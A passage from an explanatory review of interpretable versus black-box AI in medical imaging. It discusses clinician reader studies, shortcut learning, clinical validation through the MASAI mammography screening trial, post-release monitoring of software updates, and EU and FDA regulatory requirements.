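Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the model's scores (0.06). This agrees with the compression experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which two birds' heads looked alike to people but the model did not score them as similar.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and split the prototypes by class, so participants couldn't follow the calculation as the model performs it. The objection is serious because a radiologist in the pneumonia example needs the scores to see that the metal token outweighs the haze. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelming. A busy doctor is also unlikely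 to check all ten of ProtoPNet's prototypes for each prediction.

Despite these results, participants valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would give up explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Doctors might judge X-rays better than these participants judged birds, since they know what disease looks like. HIVE also had no group that made decisions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the misplaced belief.

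### Reader studies of interpretable models

The best-known positive result for an interpretable medical model comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity over time. The recordings are traces, not photographs or radiological images, so the result may not carry over to X-rays. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that compares a 50-second recording with whole recordings kept as prototypes. Rudin was one of the senior authors, and *NEJM AI* published the study in 2024.

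Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings into six categories, including seizures. They did this once with the model and once without it, two weeks apart and in random order. With the model, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. They also took longer, 32 seconds per recording compared with 25.

In Barnett and colleagues' study, users saw a prototype similar to the recording and a bar chart of the model's predictions. The study compared this only with using no AI, so users may have improved just by copying the model's top prediction. The model was more accurate than an earlier black box, but nobody in the study used that black box. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and they report the average improvement across all of them without separating the ones the model got wrong.

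A reader study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, separated the effect of showing clinicians a model's reasons from the effect of showing them its prediction. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a version of BagNet that was about as accurate as an ordinary network on held-out images (90.6% against 91.4%). Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, looked for the disease in retinal photographs under three conditions.

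| Measure | Unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlighted regions clearly saved time and may have helped with mild disease, although the difference between 61.7% and 73.3% was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. An ophthalmologist who copied every prediction would therefore have done almost as well as the group.

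When the model was wrong, neither form of help significantly changed the ophthalmologists' accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues take this to mean that the model's errors did no harm, but each condition included only 15 such images, or 90 readings, so the study could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points. The readers also knew in advance that some highlighted regions might be healthy, which may have made them more careful.

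A smaller test had less encouraging results. *Proto-Caps* describes six radiologists who diagnosed lung nodules using a prototype model. They saw its prediction alone, with scores for the nodule's features, or with both the scores and matching prototypes. The reasons raised their accuracy when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. An interpretable model's reasons, like post hoc explanations, can thus make a wrong prediction more persuasive.

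*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the most favourable result for heat maps, from a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a black-box model and heat maps than with the model alone. They also overruled its wrong predictions more often.

This conflicts less with the Michigan trial than it seems to. When a heat map highlights a supposed lesion, a radiologist can look there and check whether the lesion is real. A map that highlights the collarbones is evidence that the model's reason is bad, but it doesn't show her whether the patient has pneumonia. Heat maps may therefore help doctors check individual findings without helping them recognise a shortcut.

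In a chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own image improved accuracy more than comparisons with prototypes did. But none of these studies compared clinicians using an interpretable model with clinicians using a separate black box on the same images, so they don't establish which kind of model leads to better diagnoses.

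### Doctors treating patients and developers inspecting models

Of these experiments, only the Michigan trial measured how clinicians respond to a model that relies on a shortcut. The studies of mammograms, retinas and lung nodules tested responses to individual wrong predictions, which even a sound model sometimes makes. HIVE did the same with lay participants.

A doctor treating a patient has trouble detecting a shortcut because she sees one image at a time, and a prediction made for a bad reason may still be correct. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the metal token rule was right for 90% of patients, so a doctor who ignored the model's prediction whenever the token was highlighted would often have ignored a correct one.

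Before releasing a model, a developer can look at hundreds of images, edit a suspected cue and measure the effect. If she had a 10% chance of noticing the cue in each explanation, independently of the others, looking at 50 would give her a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of noticing it at least once. In practice the chances are not independent, because someone who doesn't recognise a scanner's signature will probably miss it every time.

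Evidence that developers find shortcuts this way comes mostly from individual cases. The IAIA-BL paper, for example, reports that an ordinary ProtoPNet was using irrelevant parts of mammograms. The closest thing to an experiment is the dog breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people tended to reject the faulty network only if they had both a warning and concept scores.

Inspection can also provide some evidence that a model is sound. Djoumessi and colleagues asked two clinicians to examine 30 healthy eyes that their model had confidently called diseased. The highlighted patches typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. The model therefore seems to have erred by giving too much weight to relevant signs. A shortcut that produced correct answers would not have appeared among those 30 images, so developers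 also need to inspect the cases their model gets right.

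## Clinical testing as an alternative to interpretability, and what regulators require

Developers can inspect a model carefully and still miss a shortcut, and doctors often follow wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation. Some researchers conclude that hospitals should worry less about how a model works and more about whether patients do better with it. Doctors already use many drugs on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood.

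### Judging models the way medicine judges drugs

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) uses the term "Validation View" for the position that a doctor is justified in using a model's output if the model has passed the tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices. On the opposing "Explanation View", the doctor must also be able to understand why the model produced that output.

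The history of breast surgery supports the Validation View. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would keep the cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong. Similarly, a model's reasons can make good medical sense even if using the model doesn't help patients.

Supporters of testing also interpret Caruana's asthma example differently. The model was right that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, given the intensive care they usually received. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who could safely go without such care. Supporters would therefore approve a model only for the decision on which researchers have tested it. That is sensible, but someone still has to notice when a model is being used for a different decision. Caruana's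 team could see the problem in the model's graphs, while a trial might have revealed it only after patients with asthma had gone home untreated.

Supporters disagree about what explanations are good for. Holm says that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) value them for developing models but not for justifying a decision about one patient. To justify such a decision, they rely on thorough validation in many different populations, including checks that marginalised groups don't do worse. Oakden-Rayner already knew about shortcuts, having been first author on the chest drain study.

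Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a model's results if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. They accept four kinds of evidence for this:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the model's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
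- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether a result reflects the problem itself or is an artefact of the model.
- *Track record.* Earlier uses of such systems have succeeded or failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge the model and its results.

The metal token rule shows why the robustness analysis matters. The rule is right for 90% of patients at the training hospital, so it would pass validation there and build a good track record. Its weakness would appear only if someone edited the token or tested the rule elsewhere.

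Durán and Jongsma object to explanations mainly because they replace one trust problem with another. A heat map, for example, comes from an algorithm that is itself hard to follow, so a doctor who relies on the map is trusting a second black box. This objection works well against post hoc explanations but less well against Rudin, because an interpretable model's explanation consists of steps in its own calculation. Durán and Jongsma also question whether restricting medicine to interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. That worry depends on such models being less capable, which Rudin disputes.

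They don't dismiss transparency altogether, and at one point they even call it necessary, which seems to conflict with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it. They also don't think that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. Two doctors could both accept a model's prediction that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, but one may give antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

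### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that claims about a model's performance carry over to new settings less well than claims about a drug's effects. A hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different patients, and any of these differences can make a model fail. Shortcuts add to the risk, and Grote cites DeGrave's COVID-19 networks as an example.

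Even a sound trial can therefore become a poor guide to later performance. In a fair trial at its own hospital, the metal token rule could outperform doctors who use only the real sign of disease. If the hospital then started putting the same token on every X-ray, the rule would classify every patient as ill, even though the patients and the disease had not changed.

Performance can also vary between hospitals that use the same product. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. The melanoma classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested had European approval as a medical device, but surgical ink around a mole raised its false alarm rate.

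Grote favours networks with interpretable parts, and his main example is IAIA-BL, the prototype model for mammograms. He doesn't claim that transparency guarantees good results in new settings, or that good results require it. In principle, developers could instead collect data so varied that they cover every case the model will be used on, or remove every confounder from the images. He thinks neither is likely to work alone in medicine, because datasets are small, privacy rules limit sharing and there are too many possible confounders to remove.

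Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object that testing and explanation are not alternatives. They accept that a model needs rigorous evaluation whether or not anyone can explain it. But trials are slow and expensive, their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, and their results can quickly go out of date. If an explanation shows that a model is clinically implausible, developers can discard it before a trial begins. With the mammogram version of ProtoPNet, for example, developers saw that the model was using irrelevant regions and redesigned it.

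Cinà and colleagues partly concede that this argument is weaker for images than for tabular data. A doctor knows what a highlighted glucose level means, but does not know what the model has recognised in a highlighted part of a scan.

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that we still hold doctors responsible for the results. Cinà and colleagues reply that only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to know how they can fail. But those specialists don't need to understand every calculation inside the machine. Auditors can find some of a black-box network's failures by editing a suspected cue or comparing results between scanners, though the network may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to test.

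Holm wants explanations for a different reason. He thinks patients should share in decisions about their treatment. He borrows an example in which a model recommends removing both of a woman's breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate, but not why this operation would be better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that doctors may sometimes rely on a validated model without an explanation. This seems more likely to be acceptable in screening than in surgery, because a suspicious mammogram leads to further tests before any treatment.

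### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the best test of the Validation View, because researchers have tested a black box there in a large randomised trial. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place within Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, 19 of whom they later excluded from the analysis, to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

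The trial used Transpara, a commercial program that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check, but it didn't show them how it had calculated the score.

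The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew afterward. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. The table combines the final results with the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

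| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
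| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44%. If the 44% counts only readings, two radiologists read about 12% of examinations, since (1 + 0.12)/2 = 0.56.

The trial was designed to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result met this standard fairly narrowly. A 12% reduction could easily arise by chance, so the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers became rarer, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the reduction as a finding. The lower numbers of large and aggressive cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues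 report them only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity also needs some interpretation. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The detection rates correspond to about 339 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 264 in the other, a difference of about 75. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found in the AI group would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from worse disease, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

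*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing the two groups at the next screening round would help settle this. If radiologists then found more cancers in the standard group, the AI group's extra cancers would mostly be ones found earlier.

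Even with these doubts, the evidence is far stronger than any for the interpretable breast models. The IAIA-BL paper tested the model's cancer predictions on 75 images.

### What the trial leaves open about the cues

A shortcut that can inflate a score on an internal test could not easily have produced the benefit measured in MASAI, where the extra cancers detected were real and specificity did not fall. If the program raised some scores because of a woman's apparent age or signs of earlier surgery, this may even have helped by sending the right mammograms to a second radiologist.

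The trial doesn't show whether the program relied on shortcuts, because it measured how well radiologists and software worked together. Every examination was read by at least one radiologist, who could dismiss a false alarm without knowing what had caused it. The radiologist could also find a cancer that the program had scored too low, but in that case there was no second reader to catch mistakes.

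A shortcut is therefore dangerous mainly because it could give cancers low scores. If the program relied partly on a scanner's characteristics, too many cancers at a clinic with different machines might score below 10 and go to only one reader. Gommers and colleagues report that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, which makes a large failure in one of those groups less likely but doesn't guarantee that the program would work equally well on another scanner.

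There is some evidence that AI also benefits screening outside Sweden's trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. But the women or clinics in such studies may differ in ways that random assignment would have balanced out.

Hospitals may also want to give the software more responsibility than it had in MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image of the breast. In the proposed workflow, AI would read every examination first, and radiologists would read only those it rated high-risk. This could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

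These figures come from past examinations, not a trial of the new workflow. The workflow also offers less protection against shortcuts, because no radiologist would look at a cancer that the software had scored low. MASAI's results can't justify this use, even though both systems would sort mammograms by risk.

### Software updates and monitoring

A drug that passes a trial keeps the same formula, but companies regularly change their software. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms and found that the share of screen-detected cancers given a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the share of these cancers whose mammograms go to only one radiologist would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%.

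That looks like an improvement, provided the new version doesn't also give many more healthy women a score of 10. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 barely changed, from 45.0% in the old version to 44.5% in the new one. A clinic that installs version 2.1 is still using software that the trial did not test. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for each update would be impractical, so clinics have to rely on smaller tests and monitoring.

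Interval cancers are the outcome that matters most, but monitoring them is slow. Doctors may take two years to discover those from one round of screening, and a single clinic will have few of them. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 16. If a new scanner made the software worse and the number rose by 30%, the clinic would see about 20. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about four, so the clinic could not be confident that anything had changed.

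Clinics can monitor other figures much sooner, such as the share of examinations that score 10 or the share of women called back for more tests. A sudden change after a new scanner arrives would be good reason to investigate. But these figures could stay the same even if the software gave high scores to the wrong women. Clinics could reduce that risk by pooling results across a whole screening programme and comparing them by scanner and software version.

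### Rules in Europe and the United States

Regulators allow black boxes to help detect cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that Transpara has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. So neither the US nor Europe requires interpretability as a general condition of approval.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add duties for high-risk systems. As adopted, the Act classes AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Makers will have to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and so that a person can oversee the system and disregard its output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

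Interpreting an output is much less demanding than following the calculation behind it. A maker could plausibly meet a requirement for interpretable output with clear instructions about what a score means and when it is unreliable, and perhaps a heat map. This might not produce effective oversight. In the Michigan trial, clinicians' accuracy fell when the models were biased, even though they were free to reject the predictions and had heat maps that showed the problem.

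The FDA's approach is closer to the Validation View. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers test AI devices on data independent of the training data, report performance for relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor performance after release. The recommendations are not binding, and a maker can follow them without building an interpretable model.

Both approaches require much less than Rudin proposed. Her stricter rule would have required regulators to ask, before allowing Transpara's use, whether an interpretable model could match it. Her milder rule would have required the company to publish how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Cinà and colleagues suggest a more modest rule that would require makers to justify the explanation method they choose. They think these methods are too immature for regulators to prescribe one.

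Reporting results by patient group would also miss many known shortcuts. Results by age, sex and race wouldn't reveal that a network recognises a hospital by its metal tokens. To reveal that, makers would have to report results by hospital and scanner, along with the prevalence of the disease in the images from each.
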